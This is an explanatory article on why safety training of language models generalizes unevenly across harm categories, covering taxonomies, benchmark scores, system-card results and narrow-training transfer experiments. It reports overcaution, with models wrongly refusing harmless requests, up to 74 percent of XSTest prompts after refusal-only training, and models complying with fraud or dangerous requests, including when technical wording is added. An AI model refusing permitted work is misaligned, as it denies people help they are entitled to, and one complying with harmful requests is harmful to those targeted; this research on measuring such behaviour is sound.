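# Uneven generalization of safety training across categories of harm

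## Safety fine-tuning, harm categories and the causes of an uneven result

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to avoid harmful responses. Developers do it after the model has learned to produce fluent text, mostly by training it on examples of harmful requests paired with the responses they want. The examples cover some kinds of harm far better than others, and the results are also uneven. A model may decline every request for hate speech but still write a sales script containing lies about the product.

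Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured such a gap in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They trained three open models of eight to nine billion parameters, in versions without their built-in safety training, to prefer safe responses, then tested them on three public collections of harmful prompts. Hate, harassment and violence made up 27.4 percent of the training prompts, and the trained models gave harmful responses to 7.1 percent of the test prompts in that category. Fraud and deception made up 2.5 percent of the training prompts, and the models gave harmful responses to 36.2 percent of the test prompts in that category.

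The models probably did badly on fraud partly because they had seen so little of it in training, but two other categories in the same experiment don't fit this explanation well. Child sexual abuse made up only 0.9 percent of the training prompts, yet the models gave no harmful responses in that category. Illegal activity made up 26.1 percent, nearly as much as hate, and the models still failed on 21.6 percent of the test prompts.

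### How the training works

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next piece of text better. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, a phishing email as readily as a recipe. Safety fine-tuning is part of the next stage, called post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by post-training towards the values in a document the company calls a constitution.

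The simplest safety fine-tuning uses supervised examples. The developer collects harmful requests, writes or generates a good response to each, and trains the model to produce that response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own written rules. A reasoning model is given the prompt and the rules and writes an answer. A second model uses the same rules to filter out unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to give the remaining answers without seeing the rules. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, it writes its own responses and receives a reward equal to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a plainly unsafe response receives no reward, however helpful it is.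 The list of categories in such a system shapes the training as well as the reporting of results.

Another kind of training uses preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses, with one response marked as better. In safety training, better should mean safer. Kumar and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one and includes a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from where it started. DPO doesn't need a separate model to score responses.

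Real pairs do not always fit the definition. Kumar and colleagues reproduce one in which a user asks for a US senator's home address. One response declines, and the other asks what the question is. The labellers marked the refusal as worse because that part of the dataset recorded which response was more helpful. The researchers used an automated judge to filter out such cases and kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

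### Harm categories and scores

A harm taxonomy is a written list of the kinds of harm a model should avoid, usually with subdivisions. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses one that Bhardwaj and colleagues published in 2024, which has 11 categories with 5 subcategories each. The deceptive sales script would go under fraud and deception, which includes false advertising, phishing and identity theft. Financial fraud, however, goes under economic harm. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, also has 11 harm categories but groups harms differently. It puts scams and phishing in the same category as psychological manipulation and misinformation, and financial crime under illegal activities.

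Fraud scores based on different taxonomies do not measure the same thing. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) counts at least ten labelling schemes that do not correspond to one another, and calls its own mapping onto six categories "a documented judgment, not a measurement". Some of the unevenness between published results comes only from differences in how the categories are defined.

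Suppose a tester writes ten prompts about fraud, five harmful and five harmless. The model refuses three of the harmful prompts, answers the fourth with general advice on spotting scams, and writes the scam email that the fifth requests. Its harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests to which it gives a harmful response, is 20 percent. Its refusal rate on those five prompts is 60 percent. The two rates do not add up to 100 percent because the advice on spotting scams is safe but is not a refusal. The model answers four of the harmless prompts and declines to explain how banks detect forged cheques. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and the over-refusal rate here is also 20 percent.

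It matters which outcomes a study reports, because a yes-or-no count of refusals misses partial compliance. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology prompts and found that nine partly complied with dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Anthropic reports harmless responses and over-refusals separately, over 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt on Anthropic's consumer site, it gave harmless responses to 99.53 percent of harmful requests and refused 0.34 percent of harmless ones.

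The ten fraud prompts can also test generalization. Suppose the developer removes every fraud example from the training data but keeps the hate speech examples, making fraud a held-out category, one that appears only in the test. If the model gave harmful responses to four of the five harmful prompts before training and to one afterwards, its harmful response rate fell from 80 to 20 percent. This improvement is transfer, meaning that training in one category made the model safer in another. The rate would fall at least as much if the model had merely learned to refuse everything, so the five harmless prompts are needed here too.

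### Explicit and implicit harm, wording and meaning

Categories sort harms by subject, and two other distinctions apply across categories. The first is between explicit harm, which is stated openly in the words of the request or response, and implicit harm, which a reader must infer from context, intent, association or consequences. Researchers use "implicit harm" in several senses, which a later section separates. The second distinction, between lexical and semantic harm, concerns what the model responds to. A lexical cue is a word or phrase that tends to occur in harmful requests, whatever the particular request means. A model that relies on such cues reacts to wording when it should react to meaning.

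| Request | Harmful? | Alarming words? | How the harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a note threatening to hurt my neighbour." | Yes | Yes | Stated openly |
| "Tell customers the warranty ends tonight. It doesn't, but they'll buy faster." | Yes | No | Stated openly |
| "My aunt signs whatever I hand her. Draft a form moving her savings to me." | Yes | No | Inferred from the aunt's trust |
| "How do I kill a process that has hijacked my terminal?" | No | Yes | No harm |

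The warranty request is explicit, since the user says outright that the claim is false, but it contains no word that a filter would catch. Explicit requests are easy to confuse with requests full of alarming words, and a test that mixes the two cannot show which is easier for a model.

Wording does affect whether models refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a competition in which people defended computer systems with permission, so every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5 percent of the prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 percent of equivalent prompts without them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that this happens because harmful training examples also contain much harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to that as well. The paper uses the term "refusal trigger" for what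 remains of a harmful example after the openly harmful words are removed. In the models' internal representations, the harmless queries they rejected were closer to these triggers than those they accepted.

Sensitivity to words can also weaken refusals of harmful requests. In the one measurement here, from *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing the word most strongly associated with refusal made small open models refuse harmful prompts less often, but the harmfulness of their responses rose only slightly, by at most 0.04 under one automated judge.

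Yuan and colleagues give an example that involves both contrasts. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two versions of a question about a pyrotechnic firing circuit. The first version reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 did the calculations. The second asks for the same information but opens by asking how to light the material at a distance, and o3 refused. This supports their view that training on refusals is brittle when intent is obscured. But the wording and the apparent purpose changed together, so the example does not show which one changed o3's response.

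OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation.

### Four causes of a poor score

A model can give many harmful responses in one category for any of four reasons. The developer may have chosen to allow the content, the training data may not have covered the category, training on other categories may have failed to transfer, or the test may have measured the category wrongly. Only missing data and failed transfer concern generalization. A decision to allow the content or a faulty test can make scores just as uneven even when the model generalizes well.

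The easiest cause to check is whether the developer permits the response, because developers often publish their rules. OpenAI once had its models refuse any request that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues explain that the company later had its models consider whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. A test built on the old rule would count that answer as a failure. The right answer can also depend on the user. For instance, OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content and eating disorders to users it believes are under 18. Comparing the test's definition of harm with the developer's written policy will reveal most of these mismatches.

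In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the policy behind the filter covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. None of those plainly includes political campaigning or unqualified professional advice, and the models may have had little reason to treat such responses as unsafe. These two had the highest harmful response rates of any named harm category, at 43.5 percent for political campaigning and 42.3 percent for unqualified professional advice.

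To show that a lack of data caused a weak result, researchers have to count the training examples and preferably add more and retrain, because the count alone gives only a correlation. Kumar and colleagues did not add fraud examples, but they trained the same models on the same pairs with a different procedure, which introduces easy pairs before hard ones and updates the model's reference point between stages. The harmful response rate on fraud dropped from 36.2 percent under ordinary DPO to 4.5 percent, so the number of fraud examples alone cannot explain the higher rate. With the new procedure, the models may have learned more from the few fraud examples or generalized more from other categories. The procedure also lets the model move further from its starting point, and stronger training overall might account for some of the gain.

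To study failed transfer, researchers need to control what goes into training. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports on models trained only on harassment and tested on chemical and biological harm, and on models trained only on illegal activity and tested on misinformation. Even with that control, the causes can be hard to separate. The researchers dropped copyright from their test because even their reference models did badly on it, and they could not tell whether the fault lay in poor training examples on copyright or in the written principles behind the training.

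Tests of released models can show that a gap exists, but rarely why. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance differ more between model families than between generations of one family, which suggests that the differences come more from each developer's post-training than from model size. Post-training includes both rules and examples, so it remains equally possible that the rules permit the responses or that the training data lacks relevant examples.

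Mismeasurement matters because the grader is usually another language model, and its errors vary by category. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same responses in six languages. They scored each judge's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gemini's safety verdicts scored 0.80 on violent and other overtly harmful requests but 0.46 on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. The other judges with scores for both groups showed a difference in the same direction. The researchers note that some of the difference is an artefact, because this kind of score falls when nearly every verdict is the same.

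Graders also react to alarming words. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared 5,000 automated decisions with human labels and found 329 errors. In 143 of them, the grader had flagged safe text that mentioned something harm-related. The grader raised 118 false alarms on violence and missed 34 harmful cases of sexual content. Such a grader would make a model look worse on violence than it is, and better on sexual content. The remedy is to check the grader against human labels in each category. Kumar and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human annotators on 93 percent of 200 responses, but they balanced that sample by model and benchmark, not by harm category. Errors could still be concentrated in one category.

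Even a developer with full access to a model can find it hard to separate the causes of an uneven result. Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate without a system prompt was almost two points below that of the earlier Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to responses about illegal substances. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave details on how to inject more safely. Many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use, and the company says it deliberately grades this test conservatively. Human reviewers would first have to compare the responses with the policy to decide which ones are failures. Only the confirmed failures would be evidence about generalization, and explaining them would require a second training run with different data.

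## Released models tested category by category

Researchers outside the AI companies rarely see a model's training data, but they can send many models the same harmful requests and count the harmful responses in each category. The companies publish similar counts in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

Early test sets also had an uneven mix of harms. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts of ten existing datasets by subject and found roughly three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. A model's overall score on those prompts would depend far more on how it handled fraud than on how it handled self-harm.

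The researchers' own benchmark gives equal weight to each of its 45 categories, with ten prompts per category, all phrased as instructions. To create the categories, the researchers merged the lists from the older datasets and split vague entries such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones, such as fraud and animal-related crimes. GPT-4 then sorted the existing prompts into the new list, and people reviewed any that didn't fit to decide whether the list needed another category. A response counted as fulfilling the request if it gave substantial help, even if it opened with an apology or a warning.

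Xie and colleagues tested 43 models, all of them now old. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 fulfilled fewer than 10 percent of the requests, while eight models, including several from the French company Mistral, fulfilled more than half. Fulfilment rates also varied widely by category. Averaged over all the models, they were lowest for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, at 10 to 11 percent. Most models gave legal advice freely, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for it. These scores partly reflect the plain style of the prompts. When the researchers added technical terms to the same requests, fulfilment rose by 8 to 18 percentage points in all eight models they tried this on.

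*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its 5,694 prompts cover 314 narrow categories, grouped into 45 broader ones. Language models drafted the prompts and people revised them. The researchers also rewrote the basic requests in an uncommon dialect and with a claim that an authority endorsed them. The main score is the refusal rate, and under the general scoring rule a response that helps with the request gets no credit for adding a disclaimer.

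Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models, whose average refusal rates ranged from 89 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to 15 percent for DBRX Instruct, an open model from Databricks. Models refused hate speech most consistently. They seldom refused to give advice in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law, and they were also lax about political persuasion and automated decision-making. In one of the automated decision prompts, the model acts as a bank's assistant and must decide on a $50,000 loan from a client's credit score, income and debts. Given a financial profile like this, most models made the decision without cautioning against using it in practice. Zeng and colleagues compared their categories with those of three earlier benchmarks, none of which covered automated decisions.

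Refusals also varied within broad categories. Nearly all the models refused to write hate speech about age, but many would write it about genetic information or occupation. Within self-harm, models refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders.

### How much ten prompts can show

With only ten prompts per category, some of the unevenness will be due to chance. Suppose a model would respond harmfully to 20 percent of requests in each of 45 categories. The chance of no harmful responses to ten prompts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so about five of the 45 categories would show none. The chance of five or more harmful responses is about 0.033, so one or two categories would show a failure rate of 50 percent or higher. The model would appear much safer in some categories than in others, even though it was equally safe in all of them. If the testers wrote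 ten new prompts for each of the worst categories, the failure rates there would on average return to 20 percent.

A perfect score in a single category is also less reassuring than it looks. A model with a true failure rate of 31 percent would still get through ten prompts without a failure about 2.5 percent of the time. By the usual 95 percent standard, then, ten safe responses rule out only failure rates above 31 percent. The limit falls as the number of prompts grows:

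| Categories | Prompts in each | Upper limit on the failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, 45 categories | 10 | 31% |
| AIR-Bench 2024, 314 narrow categories | about 18 | 19% |
| AIR-Bench 2024, 45 broader categories | about 127 | 3% |

These limits assume that each prompt is an independent draw from the category. The 18 prompts in a narrow AIR-Bench category are mostly made up of about six requests, each worded three ways. If a model always treated the three wordings alike, there would be only six independent tests, and the limit would rise from 19 percent to 46 percent. To bring the limit below 5 percent, a tester needs 72 independent prompts without a failure.

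Pooling related categories narrows the uncertainty. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all 50 prompts in the five SORRY-Bench categories for unqualified advice, which puts an upper limit of 7 percent on its compliance rate for the group. Averaging over models helps less. The 43 models gave 430 responses about harassment, but all to the same ten prompts, so the average is a good measure of how models of that time treated those requests and a poorer one of how they treated harassment in general.

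The Claude 3 models refused more than 90 percent of requests in most of the categories that Anthropic's usage policy covers, but fewer than 20 percent in regulated advice. A typical broad category has over a hundred prompts, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Newer models

The broadest recent comparison, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, August 2026), ran 46 tests on 121 models. Nine of the tests measured whether models respond safely to harmful material. For each model, the paper reports the standard deviation of its scores across a test's categories (roughly, how far a category typically lies from the average) and the gap between its best and worst categories. In the safety tests, the standard deviation averaged 5.6 points and the gap averaged 16.8 points.

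Some of that 16.8-point gap is noise, especially in tests with many small categories. One of the nine tests has 550 prompts in 14 categories, or about 39 in each. If a model were safe on 95 percent of requests in every category, its best and worst category scores on that test would still differ by about 11 points on average by chance alone. The other tests differ in size, so subtracting a single figure from the gap wouldn't correct for noise, but the real differences between categories are probably smaller than the published gap.

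The uneven scores of xAI's Grok 3 are harder to attribute to chance. On WildGuard, a collection of adversarial prompts, it scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others. WildGuard has 754 prompts, about 150 in each of its five categories, so the margin of error around a score of 70 is only about 7 points. Grok 3's successor partly closed the gap. The overall score rose from 82.5 for Grok 3 to 96.8 for Grok 4, then fell to 86.5 for Grok 4.1. Deniz and colleagues tested the smaller, faster versions of many commercial models, so their Grok 3 is Grok 3 mini and their GPT-5 is GPT-5 mini.

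The gap was much larger for harmless requests. In the tests of over-refusal, a model's best and worst categories differed by an average of 41.1 points. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests fairly evenly across categories but wrongly refuse harmless ones far more often in some categories than in others. Sampling noise also inflates this figure, because one of the tests spreads 450 prompts over 18 categories.

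Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models had a different kind of gap. The 27-billion-parameter version scored at least 98.8 on seven of the nine safety tests, but 42.2 and 31.4 on the other two, which use outside moderation systems to look for toxic and otherwise prohibited text. Its overall safety score of 85.6 doesn't reveal these two low scores. Deniz and colleagues suggest that the models' safety covers some taxonomies of harm better than others. The two tests also have their own prompts and graders, which could lower a score for reasons unrelated to the category. But most of the leading models scored above 85 on both, so the prompts and graders can't fully explain the low scores.

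In companies' system cards, the grader usually applies the company's own rules, which removes one source of confusion. OpenAI's older tests had become too easy to distinguish between recent models, so it now reports results on conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use, chosen because its existing models did not yet handle them well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. They also do not reliably show which category is weakest, since a low score may only mean that the company found harder cases in that category. A test set built from older models' failures also tends to favor a new model, which may not fail on the same cases.

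With those reservations, GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's overall assessment. The company's tests for users under 18 showed gains in all six categories, with the largest in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Its biology and cybersecurity results, from models without the full safeguards of the finished product, are less uniform:

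| Test (percent, higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe misuse: safe responses | 94.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Biology, dual use: safe responses | 91.1 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Biology, harmless requests: no over-refusal | 98.9 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| Cybersecurity, chat conversations: safety score | 98.3 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic agent tasks: safety score | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

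Both GPT-6 models became much safer in biology and slightly less safe in chats about cybersecurity. They also refused more harmless biology requests, although OpenAI found that Astra refused harmless requests less often overall. Changes of about a point may be noise. For example, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on hate in requests that combine images and text, but OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant.

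Anthropic's results have also varied between releases. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic considered the results for the later Claude Opus 5 comparable to those of Opus 4.8, with high rates of harmless responses. Claude Mythos 5.1, by Anthropic's account, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Changes to the system prompt on Anthropic's consumer site largely fixed the problems in Fable 5, and the safety instructions there also improved the results of later models. Tests of the consumer product may therefore miss weaknesses that a business would encounter when building its own product on the same model.

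### Where the developer may want an answer

A developer may well want its model to respond in some of the categories with the lowest refusal rates. An explanation of index funds, or of a clause in a tenancy agreement, is useful to most people who ask for it. Political persuasion includes ordinary work such as drafting a campaign speech. A developer could allow all of this and still forbid promises of guaranteed returns or fake letters from voters. If a test counts every answer as a failure, that developer gets a poor score for following its own rules.

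The same goes for the loan decision. The EU's AI Act classifies assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which is lawful under conditions such as human oversight. A bank that meets these conditions doesn't need a model that refuses. It makes more sense to criticize the models for their lack of caution than for not refusing.

Xie and colleagues made their categories narrow partly so that users could ignore the ones they consider acceptable, and they name legal advice as a case on which people disagree. GPT-4o's results on sexual content probably reflect a policy choice rather than patchy training. Gemini and Claude models refused nearly all ten requests for advice on adult topics, and most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most of them. GPT-4o answered most of these requests but refused every request for sexually explicit writing. This matches the Model Spec, a document on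 how OpenAI's models should behave, which the company had published in May 2024 and which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica.

Zeng and colleagues describe a similar case, though I would give it less weight. OpenAI dropped its specific rule on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10 percent of requests involving military uses.

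But the average refusal rate across all the policy's categories also fell, from above 60 percent in the older versions to below 40 percent in the newest. The military result may be part of a general loosening that had nothing to do with the rule.

Developers' policies also don't explain some of the low refusal rates. When Zeng and colleagues compared models with their developers' own usage policies, they found low refusal rates in categories the policies restrict, including regulated advice and automated decisions. These may not be failures, because a usage policy mostly governs what customers do. A company can require its customers to have a professional check financial advice and still let the model write it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the model as the entire system, without any human checks around it. But they also found that OpenAI's models failed to refuse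 some requests about fraud and the endangerment of children. A developer is unlikely to have chosen to allow those, so they are more likely to be training failures, provided the prompts really were harmful and the grader judged the responses correctly.

### Without the training data

Deniz and colleagues compare current safety training to overfitting, in which a model does well on material that resembles its training examples and badly on everything else. Their scores are consistent with this comparison, but to test it they would have to know which requests resembled the training examples, and for most released models only the developer knows that.

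Even when policy and grading errors cannot explain a low score, it could come from missing training examples or from failed transfer. High scores are just as ambiguous. Models refused child-related crimes more than almost anything else in SORRY-Bench, perhaps because developers trained heavily on them. But heavy training may not be necessary, because in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, child sexual abuse made up under one percent of the training prompts and the models still gave no harmful responses in that category. Many test prompts are also public, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise the score without making the model safer on new requests in the same category.

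Comparisons between generations have the same weakness. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4, xAI could have added examples in the weak categories, rewritten its rules or trained a more capable model, and any of these might have raised the WildGuard scores.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison in the aiXamine results is between two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Meta's own version scored 96.6 on safety. DeepSeek's version, which was trained to imitate the output of its reasoning model R1, scored 73.4. The two have the same architecture and size, so the difference probably comes from the later training. But that training differed in many ways, and the scores combine all the categories. To find out which training examples protect a model against which harms, researchers have to choose the examples themselves.

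## Training on one harm category and testing on others

Researchers can test for transfer by taking a model without safety training, giving one copy safety training on many kinds of harm and another on a single kind, and then giving both the same harmful requests. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* reports such an experiment. The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse anything. This helpful-only model gave harmful responses to 92.1 percent of 240 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

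### Harassment alone and illegal acts alone

The researchers then trained twelve copies of the helpful-only model, each on 500 ordinary helpful exchanges and 500 safe responses to harmful requests. For four copies, the broad models, the harmful requests covered weapons, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and other typical categories. For another four, the harmful requests all involved harassment, and for the last four they all involved illegal acts.

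Each group had four models because the safe responses came in four versions, each following a different constitution, or list of principles. Three constitutions were based on ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do. The fourth, called subordinate, required the model to serve goals set by humans. In each of three rounds, a much larger model criticized the helpful-only model's response using the constitution and rewrote it. For example, when asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the helpful-only model gave more than 35 suggestions. All four rewritten responses were refusals. The consequentialist version mentioned the damage to the team, and the deontological version mentioned the co-worker's dignity.

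The researchers held out chemical and biological harm from the models trained only on harassment, and misinformation from the models trained only on illegal acts. Because a harassment request can also involve a weapon, they checked the training data for overlap with the held-out categories. They used Claude and Gemini to each screen 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and removed the two prompts that were flagged. Neither Claude nor Gemini found any misinformation in 700 prompts about illegal acts.

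Every model answered each test prompt five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses as harmful or safe. The broad models gave harmful responses 4.4 to 15.8 percent of the time, depending on the constitution. The narrow models gave them 9.5 to 35.8 percent of the time, but even the worst of them was far safer than the model it started from. The researchers call this effect emergent alignment.

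The improvement was uneven, as the averages over the four constitutions show. An asterisk marks a held-out category.

| Category (number of prompts) | Before, % harmful | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 98 | 10 | 39* | 9 |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89 | 12 | 32 | 15 |
| Harassment (21) | 86 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Illegal acts (53) | 93 | 7 | 16 | 10 |
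| Misinformation (54) | 91 | 9 | 27 | 20* |
| Other harms (18) | 96 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

The harassment-only models became nearly as safe as the broad models on harassment, but they gave harmful responses to 31.9–44.3 percent of the chemical and biological prompts. The illegal-only models gave harmful responses to 13.3–28.9 percent of the misinformation prompts.

The illegal-only models' 9 percent on chemical and biological harm is slightly better than the broad models' result, but it isn't a held-out result, so it doesn't show perfect transfer. The researchers screened the illegal-acts data only for misinformation, and a request for help making a drug or a poison is both chemical and illegal. One of the chemical and biological prompts printed in the paper is a question about where to buy party drugs, and the illegal-only models may well have trained on very similar requests.

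Under all four constitutions, the illegal-only models did slightly worse on illegal acts than the broad models, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, even though the broad models had trained on fewer such requests. The differences are small for a test of 53 prompts, but they are no evidence that hundreds more examples of one kind of harm help more than the same number spread over several kinds.

Results depended on the training responses as well as the prompts. All four broad models trained on the same prompts, but the deontological model gave harmful responses to 3.0 percent of the misinformation prompts and the subordinate model to 24.1 percent. Counting the training prompts in each category would not have predicted this difference.

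### The transfer share

The harmful response rates in different categories start from different levels, and broad training lowers them by different amounts. To compare transfer between categories, one can divide the improvement from narrow training by the improvement from broad training:

transfer share = (rate before − rate after narrow training) ÷ (rate before − rate after broad training)

A share of 0 means that narrow training had no effect on the category, and a share of 1 means that it had the same effect as broad training. For the deontological models on chemical and biological harm, the share is (97.6 − 36.7) ÷ (97.6 − 7.6), or about 0.68. For misinformation, it is (90.7 − 15.2) ÷ (90.7 − 3.0), or about 0.86.

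| Constitution | Chemical and biological: broad, harassment-only (% harmful) | Share | Misinformation: broad, illegal-only (% harmful) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 13.8, 31.9 | 0.78 | 5.2, 24.4 | 0.78 |
| Deontological | 7.6, 36.7 | 0.68 | 3.0, 15.2 | 0.86 |
| Virtue ethics | 8.6, 44.3 | 0.60 | 4.1, 13.3 | 0.89 |
| Subordinate | 10.5, 44.3 | 0.61 | 24.1, 28.9 | 0.93 |

These shares are high, but they are useful only alongside the rates they come from, because a lot of harm can remain even when the share is high. The narrow deontological model has a share of 0.86, yet it gave harmful responses to misinformation prompts about five times as often as the broad one. The subordinate models have the highest share in the table, 0.93, because broad training did so little for them, and they also have the worst misinformation results.

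The broad consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethics models were about equally safe on misinformation, at 3 to 5 percent. When misinformation was missing from the training data, the consequentialist model did clearly worse than the other two. A developer who tested only the broad models would have missed this difference and seen no reason to prefer one constitution over another.

Under three of the four constitutions, the share is higher for misinformation than for chemical and biological harm. It's hard to say why, because the researchers changed the training category and the test category together. Misinformation may be easier to protect against, or illegal acts may be a better category to train on. The illegal-only models did better on the whole test than the harassment-only models under every constitution. But 147 of the 240 prompts concern chemical and biological harm, cybercrime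 or illegal acts, so most of the test was close to what those models had trained on.

The test sets are also small. With 42 prompts, a rate of 36.7 percent has a margin of error of up to 15 points either way, which would put the deontological share of 0.68 between about 0.51 and 0.84. The range for misinformation, with 54 prompts, is about 0.75 to 0.97, which overlaps with it. Chance could explain some of the differences between constitutions, though it can't explain a fall from 97.6 to 36.7 percent. The differences between constitutions are also less certain than the researchers' significance tests suggest, because the researchers counted five responses to the same prompt as five separate observations.

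The experiment covers only two pairs of categories and one model with seven billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial models. The overall rates also leave out copyright, so they describe only categories where this kind of training works.

### Transfer or general refusal

A high transfer share can result from general refusal as well as from transfer. On chemical and biological harm, a model that refused every request would have a share of 97.6 ÷ 90.0, or 1.08, relative to the broad deontological model, so it would appear to do better than a model trained on every category.

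In the Mistral experiment, the researchers tested the models on HarmBench and asked them whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics, but did not test for over-refusal.

Some evidence suggests that the narrow models hadn't simply learned to refuse. Half of their training examples were helpful answers. Their refusals also depended on the subject, since the harassment-only models refused far more consistently on harassment than on chemical weapons. They answered questions about ethics in line with their constitutions. The deontological harassment-only model agreed with 96 of 100 deontological positions, while the consequentialist one agreed with only 32. The researchers attribute this to characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. But this evidence doesn't rule out that the models would refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a request to explain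 how to kill a frozen computer process.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion but keep answering factual questions about politics. A civics tutor might need a rule like this. They measured both behaviors.

For their main training set, the researchers wrote about 40,000 harmful political prompts and instructed Qwen3-8B to write the refusals itself. A separate model checked that each response was a refusal. In an earlier version of the dataset, the first attempt had failed to produce a refusal for a fifth of the prompts. Dropping those prompts would have removed what may be the hardest cases, so they retried them with stronger instructions until only 79 prompts had no refusal.

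After four passes through these data, the model refused 84.8 percent of harmful political prompts, up from 9.5 percent. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three broad sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, fell from 0.2626 to 0.0014. By that measure alone, training on political prompts appeared to make the model almost completely safe across other kinds of harm, including malware and weapons.

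But the researchers also gave the trained model the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, which contain words or topics that people associate with harm. False refusals rose from 5 prompts (2%) before training to 185 (74%) after.

This could have happened because every example in this training run ended in a refusal. Refusing almost anything would have fitted the data as well as refusing manipulation.

General refusal explains only part of the result. If the model had refused a random 74 percent of all requests, its unsafe rate would have fallen to about 7 percent, but it fell to 0.14 percent. The model was therefore still more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one that resembled it, even though it had become far too likely to refuse either.

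The broad collections also partly overlapped with the training data in subject. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) classed as political 33 of the 160 HarmBench prompts they used. Some of the gain on HarmBench may therefore have come from requests similar to the training data.

### What harmless examples changed

López-Ávila and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of political refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. These are results after twelve passes, in percent:

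| Added to the political refusals | Harmful political prompts refused | Unsafe responses, broad collections | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 9.5 | 26.3 | 2.0 |
| Nothing | 83.6 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| General harmless examples | 79.5 | 18.5 | 13.2 |
| General harmless examples and political boundary examples | 82.8 | 18.2 | 13.2 |
| General harmless examples, answered by the model itself | 76.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 |

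When the training mixture included harmless examples, the models still refused most harmful political prompts and made far fewer false refusals, but they lost most of the improvement on the broad collections. Training on refusals alone had lowered the unsafe rate there by 26 points, while training on the mixture lowered it by only 6 to 8. The researchers generated the refusals in slightly different ways for the two conditions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

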